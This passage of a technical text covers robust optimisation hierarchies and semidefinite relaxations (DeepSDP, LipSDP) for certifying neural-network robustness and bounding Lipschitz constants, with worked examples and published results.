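Multiplying constraints on the same vector gives bounds on the new matrices. For example, $(1-z_i)(1+z_i)\ge0$ gives $S_{ii}\le1$, and $\|w\|_2\le1$ gives $\operatorname{Tr}W\le1$. These conditions lower the bound in the length example from 4.24 to 3. Bertsimas, den Hertog and colleagues leave open whether the improvement is generally worth the extra computation, and adding such conditions made no difference in their own test with log-sum-exp constraints.

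Higher levels do not always help. If $Z$ is a polyhedron, there are no nonlinear constraints on $z$, so $\Theta_2$ and $\Theta_3$ add nothing. A cone constraint has no linear inequalities on $w$, so $\Theta_2$ equals $\Theta_1$ even when $Z$ is curved. In other cases, one can solve with $\Theta_1$ and check whether the worst point $(w,z,M)$ for the solution already satisfies the additional conditions of $\Theta_2$. If it does, moving to $\Theta_2$ cannot improve the solution.

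For two balls, $\|w\|_2\le1$ and $\|z\|_2\le\gamma$, multiplying the constraints at level $\Theta_3$ limits the size of $M$ to $\gamma$. This size can be either the largest singular value or the Frobenius norm, since the two are equal for a true product. The Frobenius version is tighter, because the Frobenius norm is never smaller than the largest singular value, so the same limit excludes more matrices. The paper says that the Frobenius version takes less computation, but wrongly describes it as looser. If $(a,b,c)$ in the length example ranges over the unit ball instead of the box, limiting the largest singular value gives a bound of 3.46 and limiting the Frobenius norm gives 2.45. Limiting the sum of the singular values, which also equals the other two for a true product, gives the exact value of 1.73.

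### Shifting and splitting the data

Since $\Theta_1$ uses only linear inequalities on $z$, the description of the uncertainty set matters. A ball described by $\|z\|_2\le\gamma$ has none, which makes the first three levels useless. One remedy is to add redundant inequalities such as $-\gamma\le z_i\le\gamma$, which supply factors to multiply. The paper calls this shifting, because the inequalities are equivalent to $z+\gamma$ and $\gamma-z$ being nonnegative. The alternative, lifting, splits $z$ into $z^+-z^-$ with both parts nonnegative and requires $\|z^++z^-\|_2\le\gamma$. Shifting works for any bounded set, while this kind of lifting works only for sets defined by norms.

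The choice between shifting and splitting can greatly affect the column-by-column bound. In the length example with the box, shifting the data to lie between 0 and 2 doubles every column's contribution and gives a bound of 8.49, while splitting gives 4.24.

Bertsimas, den Hertog and colleagues compared the two on a control problem with a single scalar state, which starts at $-1$ and evolves over 20 periods. In each period the state changes by the control input plus an unknown disturbance, and the vector of all disturbances lies in a ball of radius $\gamma$. The aim is to minimise the worst-case quadratic cost. Because the uncertainty set is a single ball, the S-lemma gives the exact optimum for comparison.

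With shifted data, $\Theta_1$ gave much better solutions than the column-by-column bound, which can use either the lower or the upper limits on $z$, but not both. $\Theta_3$ reduced the gap further. Lifting did better than shifting, especially for small and moderate $\gamma$, and $\Theta_1$ with lifted data could even beat $\Theta_3$ with shifted data. As the number of periods varied, the $\Theta_3$ approximations stayed within 5% of the exact optimum and took a fraction of the computing time. Since an exact method exists for this problem, the reason to use the hierarchy here is speed.

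Their other test, which has no such exact method, uses 100 decision variables and 100 log-sum-exp constraints, with between 6 and 20 uncertain numbers in the intersection of a box and a ball of equal volume. Affine rules for the box alone ignore the ball. Including the ball through $\Theta_1$ and $\Theta_2$ consistently reduced the average gap in about the same computing time. Also lifting the data cut the gap to half that of the older methods, but took more than twice as long. Shifting had no effect because the box already bounds every uncertain number above and below.

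### Choosing between these methods and semidefinite ones

Every method here is safe, so if there is enough computing time for two, one can run both and keep the better solution. Otherwise, the structure of the problem is a good guide to which method to use.

- If a single ellipsoid contains the data on the left of a cone constraint, the S-lemma is exact. The product hierarchy is worth using only when the matrix inequality is too expensive and an error of a few percent is acceptable.
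- For a cone constraint over a polyhedron, affine rules are a sensible first choice when the nominal vector is long compared with the perturbations. They use one-sided linear inequalities directly, whereas multiplier methods based on quadratics can lose accuracy on them.
- If the nominal vector is zero or short and the uncertainty set is symmetric, a semidefinite method is safer. For a box, affine rules with a zero nominal vector only add up the column lengths, which can be too large by a factor of $\sqrt n$. The semidefinite bound on the length is at most 25% or so too large in any dimension.
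- For a semidefinite constraint with interval data, there is nothing to choose, because affine rules and the standard semidefinite approximation coincide.
- For entropies, log-sum-exp functions and other constraints that are not quadratic, the S-lemma does not apply. The natural starting point is $\Theta_1$, with as many linear inequalities in the description of $Z$ as possible.
- The column-by-column bound is the cheapest and usually the loosest. It is most useful for very large problems, or when a bound on the probability of violation matters more than the last few percent of the objective.

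## Writing a network's robustness as a quadratic problem and relaxing it

A few linear and quadratic conditions describe each ReLU in the network exactly, and the rest of the network is linear. Finding the worst-case margin is therefore a quadratic problem, and the multiplier methods of the earlier sections apply to it almost unchanged.

### From a classifier to a quadratic problem

A network with one hidden layer computes $s=Wx+b$ from the input $x$, applies the ReLU to each entry of $s$ to get $z$, and gives class $k$ the score $a_k^\top z$. We omit constant terms in the scores because they only shift the margins. We turn the question of robustness at an input $x_0$ into an optimisation problem in three steps.

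1. Choose the perturbation set. For images, the usual choice lets every pixel change by at most $\varepsilon$, so each $x_i$ lies between $l_i=x_{0,i}-\varepsilon$ and $u_i=x_{0,i}+\varepsilon$. As a quadratic condition, this is $(x_i-l_i)(x_i-u_i)\le0$. A Euclidean ball needs only the single condition $\|x-x_0\|_2^2\le\varepsilon^2$.
2. Write one worst-case margin for each rival class. The margin is $c^\top z$ with $c=a_{\text{rival}}-a_{\text{true}}$. Ten classes give nine rivals, and the input is safe if all nine maxima are negative.
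3. Replace each $z_j=\mathrm{ReLU}(s_j)$ by the conditions
$$z_j\ge0,\qquad z_j\ge s_j,\qquad z_j(z_j-s_j)=0 .$$

The equation in step 3 allows only $z_j=0$ or $z_j=s_j$, and the two inequalities rule out the smaller value. If $s_j=2$, the equation allows 0 and 2, and $z_j\ge s_j$ excludes 0. If $s_j=-2$, it allows 0 and $-2$, and $z_j\ge0$ excludes $-2$. The worst-case margin is therefore exactly

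$$\max_{x,z}\ c^\top z\quad\text{subject to}\quad z\ge0,\ \ z\ge s,\ \ z_j(z_j-s_j)=0,\ \ (x_i-l_i)(x_i-u_i)\le0,\ \ s=Wx+b .$$

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) based their certification method on this formulation in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*. For a deeper network, we repeat the ReLU conditions for every layer, using the outputs of one layer as the inputs of the next.

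Solving a separate problem for each rival is slow when there are many classes, since each image from a 1,000-class dataset requires 999 problems. In *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026) instead add one variable per rival, require that exactly one of these variables be 1 and the rest 0, and let the solver choose the rival together with the input.

The exact problem is still NP-hard. All the difficulty is in the equations $z_j(z_j-s_j)=0$, because everything else describes a convex set.

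### A network with two neurons

A small network, which Raghunathan and colleagues also use for illustration, is enough to compare the main relaxations. It has two inputs, each between $-1$ and $1$, and two hidden neurons,

$$z_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad z_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),$$

and we want the maximum of $z_1+z_2$. The sum is convex in $x$, so some corner of the box attains the maximum. The corners $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ both give 2 and the other two give 0, so the maximum is 2.

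To make this a classification problem, let $z_1+z_2$ be the rival class's score and give the true class a constant score of 2.5. The worst-case margin is $2-2.5=-0.5$, so the rival's score is below the true class's score everywhere in the box. A relaxation certifies this only if its upper bound on $z_1+z_2$ is below 2.5.

Interval arithmetic is the simplest method. Both $s_1=x_1+x_2$ and $s_2=x_1-x_2$ lie between $-2$ and $2$, so each neuron's output is at most 2 and the sum is at most 4. This bound is loose because $s_1=2$ requires $x_2=1$, while $s_2=2$ requires $x_2=-1$.

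### The triangle relaxation

The standard linear relaxation treats each neuron separately. Suppose we know that $s_j$ lies between $\ell_j$ and $h_j$, with $\ell_j<0<h_j$, so that the neuron is unstable. The ReLU is convex, so its graph lies below the straight line joining its end points, and we can replace the equation by

$$z_j\le\frac{h_j}{h_j-\ell_j}\,(s_j-\ell_j).$$

Together with $z_j\ge0$ and $z_j\ge s_j$, this defines a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the graph. A stable neuron needs no relaxation, since $z_j=s_j$ if $\ell_j\ge0$ and $z_j=0$ if $h_j\le0$. All the conditions are now linear, so the bound is the value of a linear program.

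In the example, the new condition is $z_j\le s_j/2+1$ for both neurons. Adding the two gives

$$z_1+z_2\le\tfrac12(s_1+s_2)+2=x_1+2\le3 .$$

This improves on the interval bound because $x_2$ cancels, but the resulting margin bound of $0.5$ is inconclusive. At the input $(1,0)$, the relaxation allows $z_1=z_2=1.5$, although both neurons actually output 1. Each triangle depends only on the range of its own neuron, so a large output from one neuron does not restrict the other.

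### The lifted semidefinite relaxation

To keep track of how the neurons depend on each other, Raghunathan and colleagues introduce a variable for every product of two quantities. Collect the input and the neuron outputs in a vector $v=(1,x,z)$ and put $P=vv^\top$. Write $P[x_1z_1]$ for the entry of $P$ that holds the product $x_1z_1$, and so on. Every condition of the quadratic problem is linear in these entries. For example, $z_1(z_1-s_1)=0$ becomes

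$$P[z_1^2]=P[x_1z_1]+P[x_2z_1].$$

A matrix can be written as $vv^\top$, where the first entry of $v$ is 1, exactly when its top-left entry is 1, it has no negative eigenvalue and its rank is 1. Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026) point out in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* that the rank condition is the only nonconvex part of this problem. Dropping it leaves a semidefinite problem whose value is an upper bound on the worst-case margin. We took the same step for intersections of ellipsoids when we replaced $yy^\top$ by a general matrix $X$. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)^2*, identify this step as Shor's relaxation, a general procedure for quadratic problems.

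Every $P\succeq0$ with top-left entry 1, whatever its rank, is a matrix of average products $\mathbb E[vv^\top]$ for some random vector $v$ whose first entry is always 1. The relaxation therefore allows the input and the neuron outputs to be random and imposes each condition only on average.

This gives a short formula for a single neuron. The averaged equation is $\mathbb E[z^2]=\mathbb E[zs]$, which we can rewrite as $\mathbb E[(z-s/2)^2]=\tfrac14\mathbb E[s^2]$. The average of a quantity is never larger than the root of its average square, so

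$$\mathbb E[z]\le\tfrac12\mathbb E[s]+\tfrac12\sqrt{\mathbb E[s^2]} .$$

We wrote the box with quadratic conditions in step 1 because the linear conditions $-1\le x_i\le1$ would limit only the average of $x_i$. The average of $x_i^2$ could then be as large as we like, and the bound would be infinite.

For the two neurons together, $s_1+s_2=2x_1$ and $s_1^2+s_2^2=2x_1^2+2x_2^2$, so

$$\mathbb E[z_1+z_2]\le\mathbb E[x_1]+\tfrac12\Big(\sqrt{\mathbb E[s_1^2]}+\sqrt{\mathbb E[s_2^2]}\Big),\qquad \mathbb E[s_1^2]+\mathbb E[s_2^2]\le4 .$$

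Two nonnegative numbers whose squares add up to at most 4 have a sum of at most $\sqrt8$. The bound is therefore $1+\sqrt2\approx2.41$. If both roots could equal 2 at once, the same formula would give the triangle bound, 3. The semidefinite relaxation gives a tighter bound because it includes the joint limit on $s_1$ and $s_2$.

This relaxation cannot have a smaller value, because its conditions all hold for the random vector in which $x_1$ is always $1$ and $x_2$ is $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability.

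| | $x_2=1$ | $x_2=-1$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| True value of $\mathrm{ReLU}(s_1)$ | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| $z_1$ in the relaxation | 1.71 | 0.71 | 1.21 |
| $z_1(z_1-s_1)$ | $-0.5$ | $0.5$ | 0 |

The second neuron behaves the same way with the two columns exchanged, so $z_1+z_2$ is 2.41 in both outcomes. Neither is a correct run of the network, but their errors in the ReLU equation cancel on average.

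Only the semidefinite bound certifies the example. The network has no bias terms, so every bound is proportional to the half-width of the box, and the last column gives the half-width below which each method succeeds.

| Method | Bound on $z_1+z_2$ | Bound on the margin | Certifies half-widths below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 4 | 1.5 | 0.625 |
| Triangle | 3 | 0.5 | 0.833 |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 2.41 | $-0.09$ | 1.036 |
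| True maximum | 2 | $-0.5$ | 1.25 |

For a single neuron, the triangle relaxation can be tighter than the semidefinite one. If $s$ lies between $-1$ and 3 and its average is 0, the semidefinite relaxation allows an average output of up to $\sqrt3/2\approx0.87$, while the triangle allows only 0.75. Since the triangle condition is linear, we can add it to the semidefinite problem, as Boyer and colleagues do. Adding it makes no difference in the two-neuron example, because the semidefinite bound of 1.21 is already below the triangle's limit of 1.5.

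### One multiplier for each fact

We can reach the same bound from the other side, by proving an inequality instead of enlarging a set. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, call their version of this method DeepSDP. It takes a list of quadratic facts that hold for every real run of the network, gives each fact a multiplier, and looks for the smallest $d$ for which

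$$d-c^\top z\ \ge\ \sum_i\gamma_i(x_i-l_i)(u_i-x_i)+\sum_j\Big[\lambda_jz_j(s_j-z_j)+\eta_jz_j+\nu_j(z_j-s_j)\Big]\quad\text{for all }x\text{ and }z .$$

The multipliers $\gamma_i$, $\eta_j$ and $\nu_j$ must be nonnegative. The $\lambda_j$ can have either sign because they multiply an expression that is always zero. When the network runs on an allowed input, every term on the right is nonnegative, so $c^\top z\le d$.

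Substituting $s=Wx+b$ and moving everything to the left gives a quadratic function of $x$ and $z$ that must be nonnegative everywhere. Its coefficient matrix is affine in $d$ and the multipliers, so, as with the S-lemma, this condition is a single linear matrix inequality, which a solver accepts. Its order is one more than the total number of inputs and neurons. Fazlyab and colleagues write the matrix as a sum of three parts, for the input set, the activations and the property to prove, so one can change any part without changing the others.

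In the example, the best multipliers are $\lambda_1=\lambda_2=\tfrac1{\sqrt2}$, $\gamma_1=\tfrac{2+\sqrt2}4$ and $\gamma_2=\tfrac{\sqrt2}4$, with the rest zero. For $d=1+\sqrt2$, the left side minus the right side equals

$$\tfrac{\sqrt2}{4}(z_1-z_2-x_2)^2+\tfrac{2+\sqrt2}{4}\big(x_1-(\sqrt2-1)(z_1+z_2)\big)^2+\tfrac{\sqrt2-1}{2}\big(z_1+z_2-1-\sqrt2\big)^2 .$$

A sum of squares cannot be negative, so this proves that $z_1+z_2\le1+\sqrt2$ on the whole box. Anyone can check the proof by expanding the squares, without knowing how a solver found the multipliers. More generally, according to *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (2026), giving a valid upper bound on the network's output is equivalent to proving that a polynomial is nonnegative on a set defined by polynomial conditions.

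The argument is the easy direction of the S-lemma with many conditions instead of one, so the bound is safe but may not be exact. Even the two-neuron network has eight conditions, and the best multipliers give a bound of 2.41, while the true maximum is 2.

The random vector in the table shows that no other multipliers can do better. If we average both sides of the inequality over the vector's two outcomes, every fact still holds on average, so the right side is at least zero and $d$ must be at least the average of $z_1+z_2$, which is 2.41. This is an instance of semidefinite duality. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025) show in *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* that DeepSDP is the dual of the lifted relaxation built from the same facts. The two have equal values under the usual conditions for strong duality. Azuma and colleagues also derive conditions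 under which this common value is exact for networks with one hidden layer.

The multiplier form is more useful when a solver stops early, because any multipliers that satisfy the matrix inequality give a valid upper bound, even if they are far from optimal. A nearly optimal matrix $P$ for the lifted problem does not guarantee an upper bound, because its value may lie below the true maximum.

### Other input sets and activations

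The multiplier form also makes it easy to change the perturbation set. An ellipsoid needs one multiplier and a box needs one per input. For a polytope $Hx\le h$, Fazlyab and colleagues multiply the inequalities in pairs. Since $h_i-H_i^\top x$ and $h_j-H_j^\top x$ are both nonnegative, so is their product, and $m$ inequalities give $m(m-1)/2$ such products. They also tried adding every pairwise product for a box, but this did not tighten their bounds.

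Bounds on the neurons' inputs can also tighten the bound on robustness. If interval arithmetic shows that a neuron is always on, then $z_j=s_j$, and the multiplier $\nu_j$ for this equation can take either sign. The solver can then choose from a larger set of multipliers, so the bound cannot get worse.

Activations other than the ReLU are harder to describe. Since $z=\tanh(s)$ lies between 0 and $s$, it satisfies $z(z-s)\le0$, but so does the zero function. Fazlyab and colleagues get a closer description by using bounds on $s$ and combining several such conditions. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) derives further verified quadratic constraints that fit into the same analysis, though using them for tanh takes more computation.

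### Facts about pairs of neurons

The facts used so far concern one neuron at a time, but the list can be longer. Between any two points, the slope of the ReLU's graph is between 0 and 1, so every pair of neurons satisfies

$$(z_j-z_i)\big(z_j-z_i-(s_j-s_i)\big)\le0 .$$

DeepSDP can include this fact for all pairs of neurons, even those in different layers. In Fazlyab and colleagues' experiments, leaving out pairs within the same layer did not loosen the bounds, but including pairs across layers tightened them considerably. With all pairs included, the number of multipliers grows with the square of the number of neurons.

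The difference $r_j=z_j-s_j$ is never negative. In terms of $r_j$, the ReLU equation is $z_jr_j=0$, and the pair condition reduces to $z_ir_j+z_jr_i\ge0$. This condition is therefore a weak form of the fact that products of nonnegative numbers are nonnegative. The semidefinite relaxation does not include this fact, because it limits $z_j$ and $r_j$ only on average.

In the two-neuron example, the pair condition already holds for the random vector in the table, so it does not lower the bound. But $r_1r_2$ is $-0.21$ in both outcomes, which is impossible in a real network. Adding the constraint $r_1r_2\ge0$, with its own multiplier, lowers the bound from 2.41 to $4/\sqrt3\approx2.31$.

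Zhang and colleagues study the relaxation that requires all such products to be nonnegative. It matched the exact value in 95% of their test instances, all on small networks. They also describe an exact version, due to Brown and colleagues, which requires the random vector to be nonnegative in every outcome, not only on average. If $z_j$ and $r_j$ are nonnegative in every outcome and the average of $z_jr_j$ is zero, then $z_jr_j$ is zero in every outcome. Each outcome is then a real run of the network, so the average over outcomes cannot exceed the true maximum. This version is convex, but even testing whether a matrix has the required form is NP-hard, so it is no easier to solve than the original problem.

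### Results on random and trained networks

The advantage of the semidefinite relaxation over the triangle relaxation grows with network size. Raghunathan and colleagues analyse a network with $d$ inputs between $-1$ and $1$, $m$ hidden neurons, random weights of $1$ or $-1$, and a score equal to the sum of all neuron outputs. The triangle bound is always at least $md/2$, while the semidefinite bound is, with high probability, at most a constant times $m\sqrt d+d\sqrt m$. For $m=d=10{,}000$, the triangle bound is at least 50 million and, by their argument, the semidefinite bound is at most roughly 2 million. The score at a randomly chosen corner of the input box is typically about 0.4 million, so the semidefinite bound is at most about five times the true maximum.

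Both methods get worse as networks get deeper. Fazlyab and colleagues compared average upper bounds over 100 random networks with ten inputs, each of which could change by 0.2. They computed the exact maximum by mixed-integer programming where feasible.

| Hidden layers | Exact | DeepSDP | Lifted relaxation | Linear relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.81 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 2.74 | 7.62 |
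| 3 | not computed | 11.08 | 12.21 | 50.60 |
| 5 | not computed | 218.8 | 266.3 | 3004.9 |

DeepSDP overestimates the maximum by about 5% with one layer and 24% with two. With five layers, the linear bound is almost 14 times the DeepSDP bound. The lifted relaxation is slightly looser than DeepSDP here because it does not use the facts about pairs. The linear program took negligible time, whereas DeepSDP took less than a second for one layer and 165 seconds for five.

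Raghunathan and colleagues tested their relaxation on three networks, trained by different methods, that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They used 1,000 test images and allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.1. The table gives the certified accuracy under each relaxation and the share of images still classified correctly under a strong attack, which is an upper limit on what any method could certify.

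| Network | Linear | Semidefinite | Survived the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, trained with a bound on its gradient | 3% | 80% | 85% |
| Two layers, trained with the linear relaxation | 78% | 80% | 82% |
| Four layers, trained against attacks | 0% | 82% | 91% |

The linear relaxation does well only on the network trained for it with Wong and Kolter's method. The triangle loses accuracy only at unstable neurons, which make up about 20% of that network's hidden neurons on a typical input, compared with 75% for the network in the first row. The 0% result probably understates what linear methods can do, because both relaxations used simple interval arithmetic to bound the four-layer network's hidden neurons, and tighter bounds would give smaller triangles.

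The semidefinite relaxation also needs these intermediate bounds, which limit the average squares in the hidden layers as the box does for the input. When Raghunathan and colleagues omitted them, the relaxation left more than 90% of the images uncertified.

Most of the images that remained uncertified were classified correctly by only a small margin. After the attack, the true class led the nearest rival by 1.2 on average for uncertified images and by 4.5 for certified ones. Some of the uncertified images may therefore be vulnerable to attacks that nobody found.

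The main obstacle is computing time. The semidefinite computation took about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, compared with 5 minutes for the linear program, so 1,000 images would take about 17 days on one such computer. Solvers have improved since 2018, but Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, still consider these relaxations too computationally demanding for networks with more than about 10,000 neurons. Much recent work therefore uses cone constraints that need less computation or handles the network layer by layer.

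### What one certificate covers

A certificate applies to one input, one perturbation set and one network, and changing any of the three requires a new computation.

In the two-neuron example, the certificate covers the box of inputs within 1 of the origin in each coordinate. If we enlarge the half-width to 1.05, the semidefinite bound on the margin rises to about $0.03$ and we lose the certificate, although the rival still cannot win. At a half-width of 1.3 the rival can win, since the input $(1.3,0)$ gives it a score of 2.6. The bound is positive in both cases, so its sign does not show whether the rival can win. Increasing all the first-layer weights by 5% has the same effect as enlarging the box by 5%, so even light retraining can invalidate a certificate.

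The perturbation set also determines which attacks the certificate rules out. A limit on how much each pixel can change does not cover a sticker on a road sign or a reworded sentence. Raghunathan and colleagues note that such changes have no well-defined mathematical model, so there is no set to put into the optimisation problem.

Fazlyab and colleagues studied a network that controls a system with two state variables. They took as the input set all states in which both variables lie between $-0.65$ and $0.65$, and proved that one step of the controlled system always leads from this box back into it. The same argument applies to every later step, so a single computation guarantees that a system starting in the box stays there.

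An image classifier has no such natural set. Its certified accuracy is a count of separate certificates, one for each test image, and guarantees nothing about images outside the test set. A guarantee for every possible input requires a limit on how fast the scores can change anywhere.

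## Bounding a network's sensitivity over all inputs

The Lipschitz constant of a network limits how fast its scores can change anywhere. In the Euclidean norm, it is the smallest $L$ for which

$$\|f(x)-f(y)\|_2\le L\,\|x-y\|_2\quad\text{for all }x\text{ and }y,$$

where $f(x)$ is the vector of scores. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, so in practice we compute an upper bound, which can replace $L$ in everything that follows.

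### From a margin to a certified radius

Suppose the true class leads its nearest rival by $m$ at some input. The difference between two scores is the inner product of $f(x)$ with a vector whose only nonzero entries are $1$ and $-1$, and this vector has length $\sqrt2$. An input change of length $\varepsilon$ therefore alters the difference by at most $\sqrt2L\varepsilon$, and the answer cannot change while

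$$\varepsilon<\frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

With a lead of 3 and $L=10$, the certified radius is 0.21. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) gives this rule along with LipSDP, a semidefinite method for bounding $L$. Bounding the difference between two scores directly, with the difference of their weight vectors as the output layer, often gives a larger certified radius. For ten classes this means solving 45 problems, however many inputs there are.

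Once we have $L$, certifying an input takes a single run of the network, whereas the lifted relaxation of the previous section took about 25 minutes per image. A global bound is therefore preferable when there are many inputs or they arrive one at a time and need an immediate answer. It is also useful in feedback control, where the state may go anywhere. If a system's state halves at every step and a controller adds $0.1f(x)$, any two trajectories converge if $0.5+0.1L<1$, that is, if $L<5$. Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* that such tests stay small however deep the network is, but can be very conservative because one number replaces the whole network.

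The drawback for classifiers is similar, because the constant has to cover the steepest place in the whole input space, which may be far from any real image. For a handful of important inputs, computing a separate bound at each one is usually worth the time.

### The product of layer norms

The simplest bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is the product of the largest singular values of its weight matrices. It holds because the Lipschitz constant of a composition is at most the product of its parts' constants, and a ReLU layer has constant at most 1. Other activations can have smaller constants. In *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) correct an earlier value of 1 for the sigmoid to $\tfrac14$, which lowers the bound for a network with three sigmoid layers by a factor of 64.

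The norm product can be extremely loose. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu et al., 2026) cites reported overestimates from a factor of 100 to more than $10^{20}$. One reason is that consecutive layers may stretch different directions most. Another is that the product uses only the fact that activation slopes are at most 1 in size, although the slopes of a ReLU are also never negative. Consider $\varphi(5x)-\varphi(4x)$ for an activation $\varphi$. If the slopes of $\varphi$ can be anywhere between $-1$ and $1$, the Lipschitz constant can be as large as 9. If they lie between 0 and 1, it is at most 5, because the slope of the whole expression then lies between $-4$ and $5$.

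### LipSDP for one hidden layer

LipSDP uses the lower limit on the activation function's slope as well as the upper one. In the network $f(x)=W_2\varphi(W_1x+b_1)+b_2$, the activation function $\varphi$ acts on each neuron separately, and its slope between any two points is between 0 and 1.

1. Choose two inputs $x$ and $y$, and let $\delta=x-y$. The biases cancel, so the neurons' inputs differ by $u=W_1\delta$.
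2. Let $\eta_j$ be the difference in the output of neuron $j$. Then $\eta_j=d_ju_j$ for some slope $d_j$ between 0 and 1. We treat the slopes as uncertain data that range over a box, with one dimension per neuron. The scores differ by $W_2DW_1\delta$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of slopes.
3. Since $d_j(1-d_j)\ge0$, every neuron satisfies $\eta_j(u_j-\eta_j)\ge0$. Give each neuron a multiplier $\lambda_j\ge0$ and require
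$$L^2\|\delta\|_2^2-\|W_2\eta\|_2^2\;\ge\;2\sum_j\lambda_j\,\eta_j(u_j-\eta_j)\quad\text{for all }\delta\text{ and }\eta .$$
The right side is nonnegative for any two real runs of the network, so $\|W_2\eta\|_2\le L\|\delta\|_2$.
4. Substitute $u=W_1\delta$ and collect terms. With $\Lambda$ as the diagonal matrix of multipliers, the requirement becomes
$$\begin{pmatrix}L^2I&-W_1^\top\Lambda\\-\Lambda W_1&2\Lambda-W_2^\top W_2\end{pmatrix}\succeq0 .$$

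This matrix is linear in $L^2$ and the multipliers, so a semidefinite solver can find the smallest $L^2$. The multipliers work as they did for DeepSDP, except that each fact now relates two runs of the network.

### Two networks with one input

Let $f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which is the absolute value of $x$ and has constant 1. Its weight matrices are $W_1=(1,-1)^\top$ and $W_2=(1,1)$, each with norm $\sqrt2$, so the norm product is 2. LipSDP gives the true value. With $L=1$ and both multipliers equal to 1, the left side of the requirement minus the right side is

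$$\delta^2-(\eta_1+\eta_2)^2-2\eta_1(\delta-\eta_1)-2\eta_2(-\delta-\eta_2)=(\delta-\eta_1+\eta_2)^2,$$

which is never negative.

Changing one sign gives $f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which equals $x$. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore again 1 and the norm product is again 2, but LipSDP also gives 2. The best multipliers are $\lambda_1=\lambda_2=2$, which make the difference between the two sides $(2\delta-\eta_1+\eta_2)^2+2(\eta_1+\eta_2)^2$.

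The results differ because of how the slopes combine. The first network's output changes by $(d_1-d_2)\delta$, which is at most $\delta$ in size for slopes between 0 and 1. The second network's output changes by $(d_1+d_2)\delta$, which reaches $2\delta$ when both slopes are 1. That cannot happen in the actual network, where the first neuron is active only for positive $x$ and the second only for negative $x$, so $d_1+d_2$ is always 1. LipSDP allows this case because it treats the slopes as independent.

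No method that uses only the weights can give a tighter bound here, because the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ has the same weight matrices and a slope of 2 between $-1$ and $1$. The two networks differ only in their biases, which cancelled in step 1. Kuang and colleagues construct networks with one input and $d$ hidden neurons in which changing only the biases moves the true constant from 0 to a multiple of $d$.

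In the original experiments, Fazlyab and colleagues compared their LipSDP bounds with the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which they describe as a lower bound on the true constant. The second example shows that this is not always so, because the norm there is 2 and the true constant is 1. The norm is a lower bound on the value LipSDP returns, because LipSDP always allows every slope to be 1. For networks trained on MNIST, the LipSDP bounds were close to this norm, which suggests that the semidefinite step lost little there, but they could still be far above the true constant.

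### Why the multipliers are diagonal

The 2019 paper also included LipSDP-Network, a version with multipliers for pairs of neurons. It was meant to be the most accurate of three variants, but it is wrong and can return a number below the true Lipschitz constant.

The error comes from DeepSDP's fact about pairs of neurons, which holds at one input but not for the difference between two inputs. LipSDP-Network applied it to the changes $u$ and $\eta$, assuming that

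$$(\eta_1-\eta_2)\big((u_1-u_2)-(\eta_1-\eta_2)\big)\ge0 .$$

Pauli, Koch and colleagues give a counterexample in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020). One neuron's input rises from $-1.5$ to 0, which leaves its output unchanged, and the other's rises from 0 to 1, which raises its output by 1. The input changes differ by $0.5$ and the output changes by $-1$, so the left side is $(-1)(0.5+1)=-1.5$. The two changes start from different points on the ReLU's graph, so a single curve need not relate input change to output change for both neurons.

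Their second counterexample shows how bad the result can be. The network

$$f(x)=\tanh(x+1)-\tanh(x-1)-0.5$$

is close to the cosine for $x$ between $-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$, and its steepest slope is about 0.93. Both neurons receive the same input change, so $u_1=u_2$, and the false inequality forces $\eta_1=\eta_2$. The output would then be constant, and LipSDP-Network accepts every positive $L$, however small.

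Pauli and colleagues restate the theorem with diagonal multipliers, as in the derivation above, and later work follows them. For example, ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) note in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* that the diagonal form avoids these counterexamples. The other two variants from 2019, with one multiplier per neuron or one per layer, were already diagonal and remain valid.

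### Several layers

For a network with $\ell$ hidden layers, we add up the neuron facts from every layer. Each layer's input change is the previous layer's output change times a weight matrix, so only neighbouring layers share terms:

$$\begin{pmatrix}L^2I&-W_1^\top\Lambda_1&&\\-\Lambda_1W_1&2\Lambda_1&\ddots&\\&\ddots&\ddots&-W_\ell^\top\Lambda_\ell\\&&-\Lambda_\ell W_\ell&2\Lambda_\ell-W_{\ell+1}^\top W_{\ell+1}\end{pmatrix}\succeq0 .$$

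The order of this matrix is the number of inputs plus the number of hidden neurons, and the computation required rises steeply with it. For a closely related inequality, ul Abdeen and colleagues say that the computation grows with the cube of the number of neurons. The times that Fazlyab and colleagues measured for one hidden layer are roughly consistent with this: 5 seconds for 500 neurons, 82 seconds for 1,500 and 735 seconds for 3,000.

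One way to handle a deep network is to cut it into short pieces, bound the sensitivity of each piece and multiply the bounds. For a network with 500 layers of 100 neurons, this took about 12 minutes using pieces of five layers. But every cut reintroduces some of the looseness of the norm product.

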